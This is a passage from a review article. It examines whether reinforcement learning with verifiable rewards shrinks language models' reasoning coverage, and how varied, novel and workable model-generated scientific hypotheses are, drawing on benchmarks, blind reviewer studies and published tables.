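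Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that this accounts for most of the lost problems. Zhou sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. "Boundary" problems have a success rate below 10% but a better than 40% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate of roughly 0.2% or more. Repeated sampling is useful on these problems, and training can make the model stop solving them. This is less of a risk on easy problems, where the model's main approach is already correct, or on problems the base model almost never solves anyway.

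Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, has a frozen copy of the base model try each problem eight times. If at least one answer is correct, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If none is, the method replaces the reward with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. It repeats this check every 100 steps. A problem that the base model solves 2% of the time has about an 85% chance of getting the penalty at each check. In Zhou's runs, about 70% of all problems got it.

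Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with ordinary GRPO and three times with anchoring. On the competition problems, the base model scored 10.2% at pass@1 and 69.1% at pass@256. Ordinary GRPO averaged 25.1% and 68.3%, and anchoring averaged 29.0% and 73.0%. Anchoring can only preserve successes that the base model already has. In a single further run, stopping GRPO after 300 of its 1,000 updates gave the same pass@1 as the full run and about two points more at pass@256, so stopping early may provide part of the benefit without anchoring.

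These results need independent confirmation, though the arithmetic of missed successes holds without them. In a test on 3,000 problems, Zhou reports that GRPO lost 654 boundary problems on average and that anchoring cut this to 91. But the paper also puts GRPO's losses across all kinds of problem at 201, and that total can't be smaller than the losses on boundary problems alone. One of the counts must be wrong or use a different unit. The scores for the base model and one of the GRPO runs also match, to the decimal, figures that Yue and colleagues had already published, so they don't count as an independent replication.

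### How large the loss is in newer models

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about small-scale training runs, Verma (2026) reports that RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had thirty problems, so the base model solved 20 and the trained model 19. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has only a 47% chance of solving it in 64 attempts, so luck could easily explain the one-problem difference. Verma used the result to cancel a longer training run and calls it decisive for that set-up but not a general law, which seems fair for a test that cost about three dollars.

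In a larger test, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 512 answers from Qwen3-4B and from its GRPO-trained version for each of 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that runs both models side by side. It samples from the base model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differ, about 4% of the time, and there it takes the trained model's choice. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

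| Attempts | Base model | After GRPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model was still well ahead at 64 attempts, and the two were level at 256. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the base model led by 1.5 points at 256 attempts. The loss of coverage was small and appeared only after more attempts than most people would make by hand.

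The hybrid kept nearly all the gain in accuracy, and its solve rate at 256 attempts was about six percentage points higher than the trained model's (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar but less certain. The better choices learned through RLVR therefore don't have to reduce coverage. Some of those choices are superficial. The trained model opened its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain at pass@1. In sixteen answers, the trained model averaged 3.2 distinct openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid.

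### Lucky guesses

Pass@k usually checks only the final answer, so a model can score by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models don't guess evenly, but a base model with more scattered answers could still gain an advantage at large $k$ without reasoning any better.

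Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) based their reply to Yue and colleagues on this point in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an answer as a success only if the chain of thought is also correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each chain several times and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the RLVR model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The effect was less apparent on two easier sets, and the RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva.

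They also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning. If a sound chain of thought reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and a flawed one with a lower probability $\beta$, sound chains earn an above-average reward and become more common. The proof assumes that each group of rollouts is large enough to give a stable average and contains both successes and failures. Eight rollouts on a problem with a 2% success rate usually contain no successes, so the proof doesn't cover the rare successes that Zhou is concerned with.

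Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They looked at the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but they show no sign that the base model relied on luck more than the RLVR model did.

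Programming offers a better test, because a guess almost never produces a program that passes every test case. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross there too, but Wen and colleagues cite a team whose RLVR model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the base model's advantage on AIME at very large $k$, but they can't fully explain it.

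### Whether training adds abilities

A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so a base model would write any text given enough attempts. In that sense, RLVR can never add an answer. Yue and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts. The dispute is therefore partly about how rare an answer must be to count as out of reach.

Sharpening a model's accuracy on steps it can already do can give its users a new ability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, and has about a 6% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem in about 60% of attempts.

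Several studies have looked for this kind of gain by training models to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than they had in training and build expressions of shapes they had not seen there. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems that chain two questions together raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%.

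Other studies found tighter limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately seldom solved problems that needed both, and their accuracy on problems needing a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. When fine-tuning had included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. Reinforcement learning seems able to extend a way of combining skills that the model already uses sometimes, but it is less clear whether it can teach the model a new one.

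The other main argument that reinforcement learning creates new abilities comes from longer training. ProRL, a 2025 method, trains for many more steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers reported that it expands the set of problems a model can solve. Verma did not test ProRL and leaves open whether it does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that sustained training produces a modest but real gain in reasoning, in addition to a larger effect from better formatting. It also examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model from before reinforcement learning solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

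*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the broadest recent test, compares 20 released models with the versions they started from. Those versions were already reasoning models, so the test measures what further reinforcement learning adds. Yang drew eight answers per problem and split each change in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from completing an answer before the token limit, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the loss on problems that the further-trained model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

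Most of the change came from finishing more answers when the token limit was tight, and from greater reliability when the starting model had enough room. Reach accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model solved most of these when it got more attempts, and only five cases showed real differences in physics.

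The set included ProRL v2, a later version of the recipe. At its own token limit, it reliably solved only three problems that its starting model had missed in all eight attempts. But Yang's rule doesn't count a problem as unsolved if the starting model ran out of tokens in even one attempt. Including every problem that the starting model never got right, whether or not it finished, would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. The starting models in this group solved fewer than half of such problems even with a much higher token limit, so long training may add more than the figure under Yang's rule suggests.

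*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model needs outside help to go further, since it learns nothing from a problem when none of its rollouts are correct. Yang's data include two recipes that provide such help. One puts part of a solution into every training prompt, and the other adds hints to most prompts. They had the highest reach of the twenty on the hardest physics set, but that reach was at most 1.8 points. On present evidence, RLVR mostly makes models better at what they could already sometimes do. The best case that it teaches new abilities involves combining skills, which eight attempts at a standard test problem may not reveal.

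### What carries over to hypotheses

Pass@k gives full credit if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense only if someone can identify the successful attempt without mistakes or effort. In a benchmark, the answers are already known, and a program checks each attempt against them. A biologist asking why her bacteria survive radiation has no known answer to check against, and each explanation may take weeks to test.

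The cost of testing determines which part of the curve matters to the researcher. In the worked example, the trained model was better for up to five attempts. If her laboratory can afford only five experiments, it doesn't matter to her that the trained model needs a hundred attempts to solve some problems. A long list of ideas is also less valuable if the test wrongly passes some bad ones.

The number of experiments a researcher needs depends on how many distinct ideas the model gives her, not how many answers. If twenty answers contain three explanations, she needs three experiments. A model with more varied answers gives her more to test, and many of the extra ideas will be wrong. Even on AIME, sixteen answers from Qwen3-4B's base model contained 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 after GRPO. For research, a curve showing the chance of success against the number of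 distinct ideas tested would be more useful than pass@k. The curves for the base and trained models could cross at a different point than they do on pass@k, or not at all.

Some research does have a verifier that is reliable and easy to run. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a program can measure how fast an algorithm runs. Results about pass@k apply almost directly to such research, and losing rare solutions matters when a computer can try thousands of candidates overnight.

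The link is weaker for most hypotheses. No program can check an explanation of the radiation result, so any narrowing of the biologist's hypotheses would have to carry over from RLVR on mathematics and code or come from fine-tuning and human preferences. Pass@k on competition problems can't measure that narrowing.

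## How similar the hypotheses are that models propose

Researchers have tested how varied models' hypotheses are in two ways. Some have used artificial puzzles, where a computer can list every valid explanation. Others have used published papers and compared the hypotheses using embeddings. Models repeat themselves in both kinds of test, and on published papers, different companies' models propose much the same ideas. It is much less clear that post-training causes this similarity.

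### Counting every valid explanation

HypoSpace, a benchmark from 2025, uses puzzles in which several explanations fit the same observations. In one of its three tasks, the model is given the results of interfering with parts of a system and has to propose a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

Suppose the parts are three genes, A, B and C, and switching off A changes the activity of both B and C. A may act on both directly. It may act only on B, which then acts on C, or only on C, which then acts on B. Or it may act on both directly while B also acts on C, or while C also acts on B. No other graph without loops fits the result, so there are five valid explanations.

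HypoSpace has a model propose as many hypotheses as there are valid ones, which is five here. A model might propose the chain from A through B to C twice, propose that A acts on both genes directly twice, and propose that A does nothing once. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, here 80%. Uniqueness is the share of proposals that are distinct, whether or not they fit, here 60%. Recovery is the share of all valid explanations that the model found, here two out of five, or 40%.

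A model can propose mostly valid hypotheses but recover few of the possible valid ones. On causal puzzles with six parts, 73% of GPT-4o's graphs were valid, but it repeated itself so often that it recovered only 7% of the valid graphs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 all recovered at least 99%. On larger puzzles with 160 valid graphs, every graph these three models proposed was still valid, but recovery fell to 71% for GPT-5, 72% for Gemini and 58% for Grok-4.

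That drop is less dramatic than it looks. Because of repeats, drawing 160 times at random from 160 equally likely graphs would recover only about 63% of them, which is less than GPT-5 and Gemini achieved. The developers describe the samples as independent, but independent draws would be very unlikely to produce 99% recovery on the smaller puzzles. The models had probably seen their own earlier answers, and the developers refer elsewhere to "memory-based" sampling. A scientist who asks the same question in separate conversations would therefore be likely to get more repetition than there was in these tests.

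The genetics task was harder. Each hypothesis is a logical rule that combines genes with operators such as "and" and "or". On the hardest setting, even GPT-5 and Gemini recovered slightly less than half of the valid rules. At least 96% of the valid rules that each model proposed had three operators or fewer, and no model found a new valid rule with four or five. Changing the temperature or tripling the number of samples didn't reliably help. Scientists also tend to try simple explanations first, often for good reason.

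The developers also tried HypoSpace on real data about six yeast genes. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every rule that fitted the data, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 found none. The newest model in the published results is GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may score much higher. The results also don't include any base models.

### Asking ten models instead of one

Nobody can list every valid hypothesis about a real research question, so studies of real research can only compare models' hypotheses with each other. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that when a model wrote thousands of ideas on one topic, most were duplicates. The obvious remedy is to ask other companies' models as well.

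Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested how much that helps. They gave twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, the full text of 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal PLOS Biology. Each model wrote ten separate one-sentence hypotheses extending each paper. They then compared the hypotheses using embeddings, where a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. They took this method from Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which gave its name to the tendency of different models to answer open-ended questions alike.

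| | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Similarity between companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of ideas, ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of ideas, one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Effective number of ideas, ten answers about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

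Using ten models instead of one raised the effective number of ideas by about a quarter for the materials papers and a fifth for the biology papers. The number rose for every paper, but by far less than it would have with ten independent sources of ideas. If the biologist got about three explanations from one model, ten models might give her a fourth.

The absolute scores understate the number of ideas. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers are almost certainly ten different ideas, yet they scored only 6.5 and 7.4, because texts from one field share vocabulary and style. The 3.6 for ten models could therefore correspond to five or six hypotheses that a specialist would want to test separately. The embedding still separated hypotheses about different papers, whose average similarity was 0.39 in materials science and 0.30 in biology, far below the values in the table.

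The study also didn't compare the models' hypotheses with human ones. If ten materials scientists read the same paper and each wrote one sentence proposing the next step, their ideas might overlap a lot too. The prompt encouraged overlap by requiring each hypothesis to address a gap or open question identified in the paper. Many papers end by naming one or two such questions, and a careful reader would pick one of those.

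As a baseline, Bisht and colleagues gave the models a summary of each paper's experiments and asked what hypothesis the experiments were testing. That question has one right answer, and the similarity between answers from different companies' models was 0.77 for materials and 0.81 for biology. Asking for new ideas instead lowered these figures by only 0.13 and 0.12. Bisht and colleagues argue that teams of agents that criticise and rank ideas have the same limit, because they can only choose among ideas that a model has already produced.

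### Whether reasoning models are more varied

The largest study of model-written hypotheses reached a more encouraging result for some models. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers that scientists post online before or without peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used the model o3-mini to extract each paper's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses. They then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 models and asked for hypotheses. They discarded cases where the background came too close to revealing the paper's own hypotheses.

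Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, and two were "deep research" systems, which search the web before answering. The chat models' hypotheses about a given paper were more similar to one another than those of any other group. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from those of the chat models and the papers' authors, and from each other.

Bao and colleagues also compressed the embeddings to two or three dimensions and measured how widely each group's hypotheses spread out. The reasoning models' hypotheses were again more spread out. The main compression method, t-SNE, keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. A second method gave the same result but has a similar weakness, so the comparison using the uncompressed embeddings is better evidence.

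The two groups differed in more than reasoning. Four of the five reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the chat models included several small ones, two with only 3 or 4 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues report that size alone doesn't explain the difference, but the reasoning models may also have had newer training data or better post-training. HypoSpace fits their conclusion, since its reasoning models generally recovered more explanations than its chat models. However, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found no consistent difference between reasoning models and others in how much each model varied its answers to the same marketing prompt. OpenAI's o3, one of Bao and colleagues' reasoning models, was among the most varied on one type of prompt and only average on two others.

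In the current version of their paper, Bao and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether reasoning models propose more or less varied hypotheses than people do. Each preprint in their data supplies hypotheses from a single team, so the data can't show how much independent teams would disagree about the same puzzle.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bisht and colleagues found strong convergence among recent models, most of them reasoning models, when they compared answers from different companies' models with repeated answers from one model. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models diverge more than chat models. These results are compatible, because reasoning models could be more varied than chat models and still share most of their ideas.

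The prompts probably also account for part of the difference. Bisht and colleagues gave models a whole paper, including its results and discussion, while Bao and colleagues gave them only a puzzle and some background. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared the machine learning ideas that models proposed with and without a set of relevant papers in the prompt. Ideas clustered around whatever papers the prompt contained, even when the model reasoned first. On topics in scientific and cognitive applications, all five ways of choosing the papers made the ideas better but less varied. When the researchers pooled ideas from several sets of papers, four of the five ways gave 2.5% to 5.9% more variety than using no papers. Having a single paper in the prompt may therefore have made Bisht and colleagues' hypotheses more alike.

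The amount of reasoning also differed. Bisht and colleagues ran the Google and Moonshot models at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI's models at low effort on the biology papers. If longer reasoning leads to more varied hypotheses, these settings would have hidden some of the benefit. The simplest test would be to repeat the experiment at high effort, and then again with only the puzzle from each paper.

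The similarity scores can't settle this question because the studies used different embedding models, and a score of 0.7 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from the other. *Before the Action* (2026) introduced a benchmark that scores a set of hypotheses for breadth and for how distinct their directions are, without relying on embedding distance. It also enters a reference set, taken from the source, as an anonymous competitor. The benchmark doesn't treat this set as the only right answer, since a good hypothesis may be missing from it. Scoring both studies' hypotheses this way would show whether their sets differ in research directions or mainly in wording.

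### Hypotheses that nothing is going on

A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. The biologist might propose that losing the repair gene makes no difference to survival, and that her altered bacteria received less radiation. Testing such a hypothesis can save months of work on an effect that doesn't exist.

Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise explicit null hypotheses. Scientists rarely proposed them, and all 26 models, including the deep research systems, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues think this is mainly because studies that find nothing often go unpublished, so models have few examples to learn from. The gap would then come from the models' training data rather than from post-training, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

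The comparison may also have favoured people. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and a team that found no effect may well have presented that as its hypothesis, whereas the models had to propose hypotheses before seeing any results. The models were also not asked for null hypotheses. A scientist who wants one can add a sentence to the prompt, so this shortage is much easier to fix than a shortage of ideas that nobody knows to ask for.

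### What scientists and automated judges choose

Researchers usually choose from the hypotheses a model offers, so their preferences can narrow the set again. Bao and colleagues sent scientists five model-written hypotheses about one of their own papers, chosen to differ clearly in meaning. The scientists rated each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

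An increase in an idea's rated probability of being true raised authors' willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as the same increase in novelty or feasibility. Authors also preferred ideas that resembled their own, rating them as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Social scientists gave somewhat less weight to probability than biologists and medical researchers did, perhaps because a failed experiment costs more in a laboratory.

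These are ratings of untested proposals. Authors may be right that familiar ideas are more likely to be true, or they may just find such ideas easier to believe. Either way, a model with more varied output would not help much if the scientist kept choosing the hypothesis closest to what she already thought.

Many developers use language models to rank ideas. Bao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a deep research version of o4-mini the same instructions as the scientists and compared their ratings. The models' ratings clustered slightly above the middle of the scale, and their correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35 on any question. Several automatic measures of novelty, including embedding distance from the background and the share of unusual word sequences, performed close to chance at picking which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel.

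The paper's conclusion that automated judges fail partly reflects how the researchers questioned them. When the researchers used a judge's separate ratings to infer which of two ideas it preferred, the judges agreed with the authors on novelty only 30% to 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Tied ratings are the likely reason, since they can't match a preference for either idea. When the researchers instead asked the judges directly which idea was more novel, agreement rose to between 53% and 61%. The best figure equals the 61% agreement that Bao and colleagues calculated for pairs of human reviewers at academic conferences. But the judges' answers changed when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning, so a developer would need to check that rewording the question doesn't change the ranking.

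Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it picked the higher-rated idea 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. They note that these rates are higher than the agreement between conference reviewers, but the reviewers were assessing whole papers, while the model was predicting the same kind of rating it was trained on. A reward model that learns scientists' tastes would also learn their preference for ideas like their own. If developers then trained a hypothesis generator to score well on that reward model, typicality bias could narrow the generator's ideas.

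### Post-training or shared data

Both studies tested only post-trained models, so neither can show how post-training affected the models' ideas. Bisht and colleagues present their result as evidence for the effect of preference training, but describe it only as "consistent with" that explanation. No study seems to have compared a base model's research hypotheses with those of its post-trained versions.

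Part of the reason may be that base models are awkward to test. A researcher has to write the beginning of a document and let the model continue it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used this method for stories, and it reports that base models often wrote repetitive text or something other than a story. For hypotheses, the prompt could be a paper's introduction, cut off after the words "We hypothesise that". Specialists would then have to remove the continuations that make no sense.

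The nearest published comparison, *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), starts from Qwen3-8B, a model that had already gone through post-training. The researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning designed to encourage original research ideas. They sorted the ideas into seven broad research paradigms and measured how evenly the model used them. After this training, the score rose from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to about 1.4 extra paradigms. Coverage of different types of contribution rose less, from 0.370 to 0.425.

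This shows that reinforcement learning can widen the range of a model's research ideas when that is the goal of the training. It doesn't show how ordinary post-training had already affected Qwen3-8B. The categories are also very broad, so a model could use all seven paradigms and still propose the same mechanism every time someone asked about the bacteria.

For stories, the evidence on post-training is much stronger. *Mind the Gap* compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that every measure of diversity fell for every model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) made the same comparison for eight models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. It found a large drop in the variety of meanings, which architecture and pretraining data could not explain because each pair shared both. Among the tuned models, the larger ones were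 mostly less varied than the smaller ones.

These pairs, like the Olmo 3 results, show that post-training narrows what one model writes. The similarity between different companies' models could plausibly have another cause, which is shared training data. Companies train on many of the same web pages, books and papers, so their models may learn to favour the same hypotheses before post-training begins.

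Both causes can work together. Suppose two base models each give four families of explanation with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same order. One answer from each model will come from the same family about 37% of the time. If post-training squares the probabilities and rescales them, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, this rises to 53%. Now suppose different training data had reversed the second model's order, so that the first model's most likely family is the second model's least likely. Their answers would match 14% of the time before post-training and only 4% afterwards. Post-training makes the models more alike in the first case only because they already ranked the families in the same order.

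If each company's own data and post-training recipe strongly shaped its models' ideas, two models from the same company should have much more similar ideas than two from different companies. Bao and colleagues found no evidence of this, and Bisht and colleagues found a difference in similarity of only 0.02 on both sets of papers. This is a rough test, but it suggests that most of the convergence probably comes from something the companies share, which could be training data, similar post-training methods, or fine-tuning on text written by other companies' models. Bao and colleagues suggest that data, architecture and post-training have all become more alike.

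A better experiment would train four models, one for each combination of two separate pretraining datasets and two post-training recipes. If shared data caused the convergence, models trained on the same data would propose similar hypotheses under either recipe. The similarity would instead appear between models with the same recipe if post-training caused it. Until somebody runs such an experiment on research questions, shared data is at least as good an explanation as post-training for the similarity between different companies' models. Judging from the stories, post-training probably also narrows the range of hypotheses each model proposes, but the size of that effect is unknown.

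### Narrower topics across science

Hao and colleagues looked for the same narrowing in the scientific literature in a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers. According to Bisht and colleagues' summary, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied and 22% less engagement between scientists.

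Bao and colleagues applied the same method of detecting AI use to about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They also measured the share of abstracts with no null claim, which had been falling for years but rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, especially in medicine. They attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, but other things changed in medicine in those years, including the end of the surge in COVID-19 research. A chatbot used to polish an abstract might also remove a sentence about a null result, even if the research itself hadn't changed.

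Their paper includes a simulation in which heavy use of AI reduces how much a field learns. The simulation assumes that AI makes errors more similar across studies and suppresses null results, so it can't confirm that AI does either.

Neither analysis of the literature provides much evidence about post-training. "AI" in these studies includes image classifiers, protein structure predictors and other tools that never went through RLHF, and Bao and colleagues found AI research growing in social science from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Such tools work best where data are plentiful, which is enough to draw scientists towards the same topics even if every tool gives varied answers. Bisht and colleagues use the *Nature* figures to argue that AI affects which problems scientists choose, and make their case about post-training separately.

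## Whether model-written ideas are new and whether they work

The biologist needs only one correct explanation, so a model that repeats itself could still help her if its few ideas are good. But an idea can fail to help her because somebody has already published it, because it is new but doesn't work, or because nobody recognises that it is good. Each of these failures makes the model look as if it has nothing to offer, but diversity collapse explains some of them much better than others.

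### Blind comparisons with researchers' ideas

In the best-known comparison with people, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers who study language technology to write one project proposal each. An automated system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote proposals on the same topics, all about new ways of prompting language models. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling which ones people had written. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them.

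On average, the reviewers gave the model's proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' proposals 4.84. The difference remained significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea only once, and when they compared scores from the same reviewer. The model's proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but weakly with feasibility (0.10).

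The selection of ideas favoured the model. For each topic, the system wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them by having the model judge them in pairs. Only the top few went to the reviewers. The researchers each had ten days to submit one idea, and 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the researchers placed their idea at around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared a model's picks from a long list with fairly ordinary human ideas. Someone who asks a chatbot for one suggestion doesn't get the benefit of this selection.

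Si and colleagues found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas their system generated on each topic were distinct. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding's similarity to that of any earlier idea was above 0.8. A different threshold would have given a different count, and the worked examples in the prompt may have encouraged some of the repetition. But the number of distinct ideas levelled off even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model to avoid them. Reviewers still found the system's proposals more novel than those written by researchers, so low diversity in a model's output doesn't mean that its best ideas will seem familiar.

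### What happened when people carried the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether ideas from the earlier study worked in practice by having people do the research. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one anonymous idea each. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the model had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the core method. Reviewers then scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

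The table shows the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas.

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Model ideas before | Model ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more on each measure. If all 181 reviews are treated as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher after the experiments on everything except novelty. But several reviewers scored each paper, and when each idea is counted only once, none of the final differences is significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the model's early lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas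 were better.

Si and colleagues think the main reason is that the second set of reviewers had results to look at. They could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with the best existing methods, whereas reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work. The model was also worse at planning experiments that people could afford. In six of the 24 projects based on its ideas, the researcher used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned human raters, a change that none of the human ideas required. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

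Chance probably exaggerated the fall as well. Across all the proposals in the 2024 study, the model's ideas scored about 0.4 points higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness. Among the 43 ideas in the follow-up, the gap was 1.2 points, because the sample happened to include model ideas with high early scores and human ideas with slightly low ones. These scores are noisy, so some of the extra 0.8 points or so would have disappeared in any second round of reviews. Even if all of the extra was luck, the model's ideas fell by about one point relative to the human ideas, which is a large change, though smaller than the 1.8 points in the paper.

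The fall in novelty needs a different explanation, since the methods hadn't changed. Disappointing results may have made reviewers less generous about everything. Reviewers may also recognise an old method under a new name more easily once somebody has worked it out in full.

### Ideas that were already in the literature

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that model-written research contained copied methods and to search for the sources. The experts examined 36 new proposals on their own topics, written with the software from the 2024 study, four example proposals published by Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes whole papers. A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and 4 if much of it combined methods from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked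 the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure was 36% when it included cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. The published examples did worse than the new proposals, with 5 confirmed cases out of 14 compared with 7 out of 36. The experts rated only two documents completely original.

One of the published examples proposed a way to estimate how certain a language model is of its answers. Its method matched the one in a 2023 paper step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. The paper's authors confirmed the match. Gupta and Pruthi report that the expert reviewers in the 2024 study missed it, probably because they were rating novelty and not looking for a source. A high novelty score may therefore mean only that the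 reviewer didn't know or remember the earlier paper.

Gupta and Pruthi call these cases plagiarism, but a match doesn't show how the model arrived at the method. It may have reworded a paper from its training data or its prompt, or combined standard techniques and reached the same method independently. Either way, the idea isn't new. A bigger problem is that the experts didn't search human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show that models repeat earlier work more often than people do. Telling the experts to assume copying probably also raised the scores they gave. In four cases, researchers who wrote the source papers lowered the score by at least two points, though the 24% already accounts for this.

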